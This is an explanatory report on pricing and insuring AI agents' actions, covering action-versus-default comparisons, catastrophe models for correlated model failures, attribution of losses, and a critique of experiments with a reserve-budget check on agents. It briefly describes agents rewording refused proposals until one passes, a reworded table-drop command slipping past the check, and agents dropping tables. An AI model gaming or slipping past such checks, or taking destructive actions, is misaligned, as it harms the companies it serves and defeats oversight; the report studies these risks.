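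An agent can make this worse by rewording a refused proposal until one version fits the budget. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting a bound that is too low, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five versions will get one. Trying again after each refusal is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat.

Chen acknowledges that the ordinary method generally fails when the agent's choices depend on the bound, and points to adaptive versions. These raise the margin when the bound proves too low and reduce it when the bound proves high enough, which controls the long-run share of failures. They suit frequent, small losses that are discovered quickly. If the harm from a deletion is discovered only when somebody prepares the quarterly report, the software may approve hundreds more deletions before it can correct the margin. Raising the margin also can't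 restore a database that has already been lost.

### From testing to deployment

Exchangeability also fails if the new setting differs from the one where the company collected its data, though some results may still apply. Suppose the company in the rollback example gains a customer whose servers are stressed 60% of the time instead of 20%. If rollbacks and engineers work as before on servers in the same condition, the company can keep the outage rates for each condition and change only how often servers are stressed. Rolling back every time would then cause outages in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4% of cases, and the default would cause them in 12.8%.

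If the new customer has its own engineers, the old outage rates for the default no longer apply, although those for rollbacks may. If the firm knew that these engineers respond no faster and no better than the old ones, it could still rule out the default without knowing its exact outage rate. That rate would be at least 12.8%, twice the rate for rolling back.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, develop this approach for more complicated systems. The user supplies a causal diagram and marks which parts may differ between settings. Where the old data do not determine an action's result in the new setting, the method calculates bounds on that result. It then discards actions that cannot be the best and tests only the rest. Its performance guarantee depends on the bounds being valid, so it does not protect a firm that overlooked a difference between the settings.

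The agent itself may behave differently in a new setting, which would change the continuation policy. Bellot and colleagues study how much can be inferred about this from past behaviour, for an agent that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old setting and always picks what it expects to be best. In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The researchers construct two internal models for the system that fit all the observations equally well. If the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the system would choose the first treatment under one model and the second treatment under the other, so nobody could tell from its record which it would choose.

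In other cases, past behaviour can rule out some decisions, and watching the agent in several settings rules out more. But this works only if somebody can specify what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour cannot rule out any decision if the agent knows only that some part of its environment will be different, not how.

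## When are event frequencies needed, and can the two methods be combined?

Even if a company prices each of its agents' actions correctly, it may not know how bad its worst year could be, because that depends on how often actions go wrong together. Comparing one action with its default gives no information about the other actions.

### A thousand agents with one weakness

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents at different companies. Each has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year, and there would be no losses if the agents always took their defaults. The insurer should expect to pay 1,000 × 0.1% × $1 million = $1 million a year. This average is the same whether the agents fail independently or all at once.

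The range of possible annual losses depends heavily on whether the agents fail independently. If they do, ten or more losses in one year are nearly impossible. But if all 1,000 agents use the same language model, and the losses come only from a flaw in that model, there is a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion. Insurers call it accumulation when many losses arise together from one cause.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
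|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a year without losses | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of losing at least $10 million | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $4.4 million | $100 million |

With independent failures, an insurer that holds $5 million can pay every claim in about 99.94% of years. With a shared cause, $5 million is enough in 99.9% of years, but in the remaining years the insurer is $995 million short. An insurer that looked only at the 1-in-200-year loss would miss this danger. That loss is $4 million for the independent agents and zero for the agents with a shared flaw, because the flaw appears only once in 1,000 years.

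The extra risk of each agent doesn't distinguish independent failures from failures with a shared cause either. By the entropic measure, with γ set to one per million dollars, running one agent for a year has an extra risk of about $1,717 in both cases. For 1,000 agents this adds up to $1.7 million, which is also the entropic risk of the whole portfolio if the failures are independent. If they share one cause, the portfolio's risk is about $993 million. To calculate this, the insurer has to know how often the shared flaw occurs and how many agents it affects. A running total of one company's exposure, like the one Chen proposes, can't provide this information, because the company owns only one of the 1,000 agents.

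### Running the event model twice

An event model can also compare decisions if the insurer runs it under two policies, one that permits an action and one that imposes the default. Both runs use the same outside events, such as supplier failures. The modeller changes only the rule that governs the agents, then recalculates the losses. In Pearl's terms this still compares two interventions, but it produces two yearly loss curves instead of two forecasts for one action.

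Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 websites, each with two ordinary faulty releases a year. The agents either roll these back or record a proposal, with the same expected losses as before ($690 and $6,000). Two rare events can affect every site at once. About once in 50 years, a software component shared by all the sites fails. Agents could roll back within a minute, but engineers would take five hours because everyone would need the same help. About once in 100 years, a faulty update to the agents' language model makes them try to restore the wrong version of every site, which would cost $100,000 per site. If the agents can only record proposals, engineers reject all of these restorations.

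| | Yearly rate | Loss if agents may roll back | Loss if agents record proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faulty release | 2,000 | $690 each | $6,000 each |
| Shared component fails | 0.02 | $0.7 million | $60 million |
| Faulty model update | 0.01 | $100 million | $0 |
| Average annual loss | | $2.4 million | $13.2 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | | $101 million | $72 million |

Letting the agents roll back saves $10.8 million in an average year but raises the 1-in-200-year loss by about $29 million. A check of ordinary releases alone would show an expected saving of $5,310 every time and would never include either of the rare events.

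The insurer can compare the two effects if it knows its cost of capital. If investors require a return of 10% a year, another $29 million of capital costs $2.9 million a year, so permission is still worth about $7.9 million a year. The two runs also suggest that updating the sites in stages would reduce losses in the worst years more than forbidding rollbacks would. If a faulty update reached only a tenth of the sites before somebody noticed, it would cost $10 million, and the 1-in-200-year loss with permission would fall to about $11 million.

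The comparison is valid only if the modeller changes everything that the policy would change. The component's failure rate can stay the same because the agents have no influence on it, but the engineers' response time must change because they would receive 1,000 proposals at once. Using $6,000 per site for that event would underestimate the 1-in-200-year loss under the default at $18 million instead of $72 million, making waiting look far safer than it is.

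Using the same simulated years for both policies also lets us compare them year by year, and permission would be cheaper in about 99% of years. Unlike the averages and the 1-in-200-year losses, this figure depends on which events occur together in the two runs. Using the same years is reasonable here because the component and the model update would fail in the same years under either policy.

### Credits for protective measures

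Insurers already use catastrophe models to make a similar comparison. The NAIC lists calculating premium credits for protective measures among the uses of these models. To set such a credit, an insurer needs to compare losses on the same property with and without the measure.

In the earlier storm example, the insurer's average annual loss on $40 million of warehouses was $170,000. Suppose stronger roofs halve the damage from every storm. The insured losses fall from $1 million, $5 million and $20 million to $0.4 million, $2.4 million and $11.8 million, which lowers the average annual loss to $91,000. The roofs therefore justify a credit of up to $79,000 a year. The insurer saves less than half of its average annual loss because the policy already capped its payment for the extreme storm, and the owner gets the rest of the benefit.

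An insurer could instead compare the claims of customers who have strong roofs with the claims of those who don't. But owners who pay for strong roofs may also be more careful in other ways, such as repairing their gutters, so carefulness may be a confounder. This hardly matters for pricing as long as the same kind of owner keeps buying strong roofs, but it does matter a great deal when the insurer tells other owners what a new roof would save, or when a discount leads less careful owners to install one.

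Insurance discounts for security measures raise the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, reports that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. The blueprint recommends similar discounts for agents with good safeguards. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the other contributors come from insurers, universities and AI laboratories.

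Trout and colleagues also argue that insurers can reduce losses by requiring security measures and advising their customers. They cite the most successful quarter of large US cyber insurers, which paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. But these insurers were selected for their low claims, so they would do better than average even if the only difference were luck. A survey of German businesses is more informative. It found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. However, companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Measuring the effect of the insurers' advice would require comparing similar companies that did and didn't receive it.

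### How much of a loss to attribute to a cause

Climate scientists regularly combine event frequencies with interventions. To study a heatwave, they run a climate model many times with human greenhouse gas emissions and many times without them, and compare how often such a heatwave occurs. If its yearly probability is p1 with the emissions and p0 without them, the fraction of attributable risk is

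1 − p0/p1.

A company could calculate the fraction for a policy that lets its agents drop tables. If the policy raised the yearly chance of a major data loss from 1% (p0) to 4% (p1), the fraction would be 75%.

In *Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2016) call the chance that the policy caused such a loss, given that the loss occurred, the probability of necessary causation. In the billing example, it was the chance that waiting would have prevented a given wrong invoice. They explain that this probability equals the fraction of attributable risk, here 75%, if two conditions hold.

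One condition is exogeneity, which roughly means that there are no confounders. Climate models satisfy it because researchers set the emissions. Companies choose their own policies, so the condition can easily fail. Suppose 500 companies let agents drop tables and 20 of them (4%) lose important data, while 500 others require approval and five of them (1%) lose data. The fraction is (4% − 1%) / 4% = 75%. But if the companies that permit deletions also have worse backups, 15 of their 20 losses might have happened anyway. The policy would then have caused only five of the 20, or 25%.

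Hannart and colleagues give a general formula for this correction:

1 − p0/p1 + (p0 − q)/r.

Here, q is the probability of a loss if every company required approval, and r is the share of all companies that both permit deletions and suffer a loss. In the example, q and r are both 20/1,000, so the result is 0.75 + (0.01 − 0.02)/0.02 = 0.25.

The other condition is monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened. Hannart and colleagues consider this realistic for many climate events, since it is hard to imagine emissions stopping a heatwave. Rollbacks clearly violate monotonicity because they prevent some outages and cause others. If exogeneity holds but monotonicity doesn't, the fraction is only a lower limit, as in the billing example, so if it is 75%, the true value is between 75% and 100%.

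A cause can be necessary without being sufficient. The probability of sufficient causation is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the event in a case where neither occurred. Under the same two conditions, it is 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which is only 3% for the data losses. Hannart and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who fires a gun in a seemingly empty place and hits a person a kilometre away. The victim would have been unharmed without the shot, but such a shot almost never hits anyone. A court cares about the first fact, but forecasting the harm from future shots also requires the second.

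The paper's main example is the European heatwave of 2003. The researchers treat such a summer as a 1-in-125-year event with human emissions and a 1-in-1,250-year event without them. The probability that the emissions were necessary is 90%, and the probability that they were sufficient is 0.7%. For at least one such heatwave in 200 years, both probabilities are about 80%, assuming constant yearly rates, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. An insurer asking about a one-year policy and a company asking about a system's lifetime can therefore get very different answers from the same rates.

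The 90% is uncertain because the researchers chose both return periods from wide ranges, 100 to 1,000 years with the emissions and 350 to 2,500 without them. Using 350 years instead of 1,250 for the return period without the emissions would lower the result to 64%. Climate scientists can usually run a large model only 10 to 100 times, far too few to count events this rare, so they fit a statistical curve to the simulated temperatures and extrapolate. A simulated agent takes less computing to run than a climate model, but its rarest failures pose the same problem.

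Pearl has criticised the term "attributable risk" because the ratio by itself describes only a change in frequency. The ratio describes a causal effect when the two probabilities come from interventions, and it can be applied to an individual event when the other conditions also hold.

Observations can partially check such models. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) recommends combining model experiments with Granger causality, which, roughly, tests whether past values of one quantity help to predict another. Granger causality needs no computationally intensive simulations and can give an answer soon after a disaster. The paper argues that confidence should increase when both approaches reach similar conclusions. This is reasonable if their errors have different sources, although a missing confounder could still bias the observational result.

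### How past events could have been worse

Frequencies are hard to estimate for disasters that have rarely or never happened. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) suggests learning more from near misses. The analyst treats a past event as one of many possible outcomes, lists some of the others, and estimates the loss and probability of each. The results can be used to supplement a catastrophe model's event set or check its extreme losses.

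One of Woo's examples is the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Before 1995 it had not erupted since 1630, so a simple count gives a yearly probability of less than 0.3%. But there had been periods of unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, which may have been failed eruptions. Woo multiplies the frequency of unrest by the probability that a period of unrest leads to an eruption, and gets about 1% a year. With three periods in a century, this implies that about one in three would end in an eruption. The volcano did erupt in 1995, but that is only weak evidence for the higher figure, especially as Woo chose the example knowing what had happened. Still, the method uses information that a list of eruptions leaves out.

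A company can use near misses by its agents in the same way. Suppose it has never lost an important table. It can estimate very little from that record alone, but its agents proposed dropping such a table 40 times last year, and engineers stopped them each time. If engineers miss one such proposal in 200 during tests, the company should expect 0.2 damaging deletions a year, or one every five years.

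*Reimagining History* (Lloyd's, 2017) calls the search for worse outcomes "downward counterfactual analysis". One of its questions is what would have happened if the wind had blown onshore during the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Worse outcomes are useful for testing whether an insurer would survive, but on their own they don't show how often such events would occur. An analyst who counted only the ways near misses could have become disasters, and not the ways real disasters could have been avoided, would overestimate the risk.

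This use of "counterfactual" also differs from Pearl's usual procedure, which changes a decision and keeps the random influences as the evidence suggests they were. Woo often leaves people's decisions unchanged and changes things that nobody controlled, such as the path of a storm. This can improve an estimate of how often storms hit a city, but it doesn't measure the benefit of evacuating the city.

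One analysis can include both kinds of change. Thailand's floods of 2011 caused insured losses of nearly $15 billion. Woo notes that rainfall had been similar in 1995, but many of the facilities that flooded in 2011 had stayed dry because two dams held back much of the water. In 2011 the government had kept the reservoirs high, and the dams had to release water when they filled up. An analyst could rerun 1995 with a higher tide, which varies history, or with fuller reservoirs, which changes a decision. Only the second rerun is relevant to how the government should manage its dams. Changing both at once produces a plausible disaster but doesn't show how much of the damage came from the reservoirs.

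Insurers have applied the method to cyber-attacks. In *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling*, a joint white paper by Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) started from real incidents and asked what could have made them more severe. The WannaCry attack, for example, inspired a scenario in which malware spreads by itself from company to company. Making an attack more harmful didn't always increase the insured loss. An attack on a power grid might do enormous damage, but cyber policies often exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

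The damage in these scenarios depends heavily on companies' security. In the self-spreading scenario, the malware disables about 1.2% of companies with the best security, for an average of two days, and 17% of those with the worst, for an average of 14 days. In the most severe case, the modelled losses are more than twice the market's yearly premiums.

The team chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios, because no available data could justify them and the extra calculations would create "an illusion of sophistication". An insurer can still use the results to check whether it has enough capital to survive a scenario. Setting a premium is harder because it depends on how often the loss happens. A loss of twice the yearly premiums would add 2% of premiums to the average annual loss if it happened once a century, but 10% if it happened every 20 years.

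### What insurers know about agents

Insurers of AI agents have the same difficulty. Trout and colleagues describe the data on losses as scarce but growing quickly. An agent's failure can go unnoticed because the agent keeps working and produces plausible but wrong results. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, and public databases of AI incidents rarely give the cost. The blueprint therefore proposes that insurers share anonymised records of incidents and near misses, and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents.

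Even a good record may go out of date quickly. The blueprint estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. Yearly totals and rates per use can also move in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents therefore increased about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. According to the blueprint, the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident. If the trend is real, an insurer that charged by company size would underestimate the growth in claims, while one that applied the 2023 rate per use to current usage would overestimate it.

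To fill the gap, the blueprint recommends testing each system. Performance evaluations measure how often an agent fails under normal conditions. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent misbehave, indicates how severe failures can be. The proposed premium is the average cost of a failure times its probability per use times the amount of use, adjusted for the system's safeguards, its industry and accumulation, plus a profit margin for the insurer.

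For example, suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, one in 100,000 goes wrong, and each failure costs $50,000. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. If good safeguards reduce this by 20%, work in finance raises it by 50% and accumulation adds 10%, the figure becomes $660,000. If 10% of the premium is profit, the premium is about $733,000.

The factor for accumulation is the hardest to estimate. In the example of 1,000 agents, an insurer needs $5 million of capital if the agents are independent. At a 10% return, that costs $0.5 million a year, and the factor is about 1.5. If all the agents share one flaw and the insurer wants to be able to cover the resulting losses, it needs $1 billion of capital, which costs $100 million a year, and the factor is about 101. Performance evaluations don't help to choose between these figures, because even a million tests of one agent can show only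 how often it fails, not whether a thousand others would fail on the same day.

Spreading the agents over several models would reduce the loss from any one flaw. With ten equally popular models whose flaws are independent, the chance of a flaw in a given year rises to about 1%, but each flaw costs $100 million instead of $1 billion. The actual market is more concentrated. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments. In 2025 one of them, OpenAI, released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then reversed it about a week later. A similar update that affected how agents handle databases could reach thousands of insured companies at once.

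Some features of the market reduce this danger. Many developers keep a second provider ready in case the first fails, and providers offer several models with different weaknesses. These backups work best when a model stops responding, and less well when it keeps running and makes mistakes that nobody notices. Agents may also cause losses by reacting to each other, as automated trading programs have done in stock market crashes, and a second provider would not prevent that.

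The blueprint describes accumulation as currently low or manageable, mainly because most agents still do narrow tasks, but predicts that this will change quickly. Insurers limit their exposure by excluding large failures at model providers and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. The blueprint calls for formal catastrophe scenarios with estimated losses, and for records of how many agents depend on the same models, cloud services and tools. CyberCube's proposed families of AI events are a start on such scenarios, but they don't yet include yearly rates.

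Nuclear insurance suggests that careful study of how a system fails can produce a useful frequency before many accidents have happened. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, with very little experience to go on. A later study found this to be roughly right, whereas a government report of the time had put the figure at once in 20,000. Trout and colleagues attribute the insurers' success partly to inspections and specialist engineers. One good estimate doesn't prove that the approach will work for agents, whose designs change much faster than those of reactors.

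### Choosing the method for the question

An insurer and the companies it covers make different decisions, so they need more than one of these calculations. The answers below come from the rollback and data loss examples.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should the agent roll back this website now? | Compare the action with its default | Rolling back has an expected loss $5,310 lower |
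| How much could all the agents cost in a very bad year? | Run an event model that includes shared causes | $101 million once in 200 years |
| Should agents be allowed to roll back without approval? | Run the event model under both policies | The average annual loss falls by $10.8 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss rises by $29 million |
| Did letting agents drop tables cause this data loss? | Compare the frequencies with and without permission, then examine the case | 75% to 100% likely before examining the case, if exogeneity holds |

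## What have experiments on pricing agent actions shown?

Chen tested the pricing software in May 2026 on four sets of tasks. In the largest, three language models (gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) each made 30 attempts at each of four database jobs, such as clearing out stale data, with nothing blocking their actions. Chen recorded the actions they proposed in these 360 runs and replayed them through the software with different budgets. The second set was five simulated customer-service cases. The other two were published records of an older model, GPT-4o, working as a service agent for a retailer (30 records) and an airline (30 records). These records come from τ-bench, a public test of how well agents use tools.

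Each run starts with a reserve budget. The software subtracts a reserve (the estimated extra loss plus a safety margin) from this budget for every action it allows. Chen measures the share of authority released, meaning the share of the agent's proposed changes that went ahead, usually giving serious changes more weight. In the retail records, for example, a budget of 250 units was enough for 21 of the 43 actions that needed a reserve, but these were mostly the less serious ones and made up only 26% of the authority.

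| Tasks | Budget that releases half | Budget that releases three quarters | Budget that releases 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Databases | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

For the database, Chen gives two values for the budget that releases half of the authority. The text says it is above 8,000, the largest budget tested, but a table lists it as 6,457. Chen also reports that the software released up to 55% of the authority within the tested range, so it must have passed 50% below 8,000, which makes 6,457 more plausible. That figure is probably an interpolation between two tested budgets, 6,250 and 6,500.

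### The database runs

| Budget | Average loss per run | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

Losses were zero at budgets of 5,500 or less because no action that needed a reserve fitted into them. Two such actions would need more than 11,000, so even with a budget of 8,000 the software never allowed more than one per run. At budgets between 5,750 and 6,250, that action could be a recoverable change, such as editing rows. At 6,500 it could also be dropping a table, and the average loss quadrupled.

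At 6,500, the software still prevented about 12% of the loss, although Chen describes the loss there as matching the loss without the software. Without it, the three models lost $988, $1,013 and $1,226 per run. Their average, about $1,075, is above the range of $894 to $996 that Chen gives for sampling error at 6,500. At 8,000, the software prevented the same share of the loss but blocked at least 45% of the authority, which is a poor trade-off.

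### When refusals also cost money

The refund simulation includes a cost for refusing legitimate requests, so it can show whether the software blocks too much. Its five cases are a routine return, a refund with signs of fraud, a small coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. Chen also tried a fixed cap, which compares each action with one limit and has no budget.

| Check | Authority released | Average loss |
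|---|---|---|
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap | 75% | $287 |
| None | 100% | $302 |

With a budget of 700, the software released slightly more authority than the fixed cap and had about half the loss. This is the paper's best evidence that pricing actions one by one can do better than a simple rule. The evidence is limited because Chen wrote the five cases, chose the size of each loss and reports only one cap, when a different cap might have done better.

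In these five cases, the smallest budget, which allowed only actions that need no reserve, had the lowest loss. Including the cost of refusing legitimate requests didn't change the ranking. A company choosing a budget would also have to count what it gains when the agent completes a request, which the simulation doesn't measure.

The retail and airline records can't show whether the software prevented a loss, because it read recorded actions, no simulated customer or airline responded to its decisions, and Chen calculated the losses from the reserves themselves. The records do show how abruptly an agent's authority can increase. In the airline set, the calculated loss rose from 25 to 356 units when the budget went from 500 to 750, because the larger budget was enough to allow flight bookings.

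### Live agents

Replaying the same proposals makes it easy to compare budgets, since any difference comes from the software. But it doesn't show how agents respond to a refusal, so Chen also ran the three models live on two tasks. One was to retire a table that looked unused but that other things depended on, and the other was to clean up rows marked as stale. Each model did each task five times under each of five conditions, for a total of 150 runs. The conditions were: without the software, and with each of two versions of it at budgets of 500 and 6,500.

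With a budget of 500, the standard version of the software prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs, $1,350 per run for the table and $700 per run for the rows. Chen presents this as evidence that the software prevents losses in every run, not just on average. But the reserve for dropping the table was about 6,400, so a budget of 500 could never have allowed it. The result shows that the software enforced its budget and that no agent found a way around it. A rule against dropping tables should have protected the table equally well. One of the 30 runs also included a failed call to the model's service, so that run is weaker evidence about the agent's behaviour.

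A budget of 6,500 was large enough for the software to allow the deletion. The two GPT models dropped the table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped it in two of five, so its average loss was $540 instead of $1,350. It never proposed the deletion in the other three runs, so the software did not cause the difference. With only five runs, DeepSeek's true rate of dropping the table could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

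The models also differed in how many further actions needing a reserve they proposed after a refusal. On the table task, gpt-5.4-mini proposed an average of two, compared with one for gpt-4.1-mini. On the row task the order was reversed, with an average of 1.2 for gpt-5.4-mini and 2.4 for gpt-4.1-mini.

Chen separately checked whether rewording an action could lower its reserve. In one test, a command to drop a table arrived through a general-purpose database tool. The software misclassified it as an ordinary external commitment, set a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000, and let it run on a budget of 500. Chen fixed this by making the software parse the command before setting a reserve, but the fix covers only the kinds of command in the test.

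### Whether the prices were right

The reserve for dropping the table was about 6,400, nearly five times the actual loss of $1,350. The reserve for cleaning up the rows was about 5,750, roughly eight times the loss of $700. In both cases the reserve exceeded the loss by about 5,050, which suggests that most of each reserve was the same safety margin and only a small part depended on the action. Dropping the table therefore used only 11% more of the agent's budget than cleaning up the rows, although it did almost twice as much damage.

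The margin also affects the comparison between different kinds of work. The budget that releases half of the authority is 22 times as high for databases as for refunds. Chen attributes this to how hard the worst actions in each set are to reverse, which probably explains part of the gap. But the average loss without any check was only about 3.6 times as high for databases, so much of the gap must come from how the software sets its reserves. In the rewording test, the software reserved only 1,000 for dropping a table.

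Because reserves are deliberately high, a test of whether the prices are accurate should use the estimate before the margin is added. A researcher could take many proposed deletions, have the software randomly allow some and impose the default on the others, and compare the average difference in loss with the average estimate. The live runs come close to this. Chen ran the same task with and without the software and found a difference of $1,350 for the table, which is a measured causal effect of the check in a test environment. Chen does not compare this difference with the software's own estimate of the extra risk.

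Even a perfect match would have shown little, because Chen's loss model fixed the loss from dropping the table and the table always mattered. The test left out the hard part of the original problem, which is that the table matters in perhaps two cases out of 100. A better test would mix tables that matter with tables that don't, without telling the software which are which.

Comparing Chen's method with a price based on event frequencies, such as the premium formula of Trout and colleagues, would require the same mixture. Chen did not make this comparison. In the live task, every deletion cost $1,350, so the average past loss per deletion would have been an exact price. Comparing an action with its default can improve on this average only if some deletions are more dangerous than others and the software can tell them apart.

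The May experiments provide little evidence that tolls improve outcomes outside the five refund cases, and Chen does not claim that tolls improve them in general. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments or published a detailed critique. In June, Chen reused some of the runs to study what operators gain from failed calls, but did not test whether the reserves were accurate.

### Prices for whole tasks

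Another research group published a different approach in June 2026 and revised it in August. It prices a whole task from a record of what the agent did and which customer it acted for. Each step gets a risk score based on how much the step affects, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task the step happens and how clearly the logs would link the agent to any damage. The method multiplies these factors by how irreversible the step is, so reading a file always scores zero. A formula converts the scores into a probability of failure, and the customer's assets determine how much could be lost.

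In one of the group's examples, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then runs a migration on a live database. The estimated chance of failure is about 5% while the agent only reads files, 6% after it edits the program and 23% after the migration. A final harmless query lowers it to 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450.

Unlike Chen, the group compared its prices with a price based on average losses. In 25,000 simulated tasks, charging every customer of a product the same premium gave an average error of $17,700. Pricing each task from its record reduced the error to $569. But the simulation's design favoured this method. For each task, the program drew a hidden probability of failure and generated the agent's steps from it, with some random noise, so the steps reflected most of what the method had to predict.

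The group also assigned 1,000 real records of coding agents to four invented types of customer. The losses were invented too, calculated by fixed rules from the steps in each record and the customer's assets. A price based on the same steps and assets should predict these losses well, whether or not the rules are realistic. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but in the reviewed sheet the reasoning behind the loss is marked as fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest.

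One test used a real outcome, although it was task failure and not financial loss. In 5,000 records, a failed run had a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores contain some information, but much less than the simulated results suggest.

The group's rule for stepping in resembles Chen's comparison, with human review in place of the safe default. An action goes to review if the review is expected to reduce claims by more than it costs. This compares two interventions, reviewing the action and letting it run, by the difference in their expected claims.

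| Rule applied to the 1,000 real records | Tasks with an intervention | Average loss in the worst 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every deletion, database action and payment | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The second rule reduced the worst calculated losses by 72% compared with letting everything run, and it interrupted fewer tasks than the first. Nobody reviewed or stopped any agent. The researchers calculated each loss by rule and subtracted the share they assumed an intervention would prevent, so the 72% depends on how well they assumed reviews work. To measure the effect, they would have to run the agents again, assign reviews at random and compare the results. That would also show how often reviewers approve harmful actions and what agents do after a refusal.
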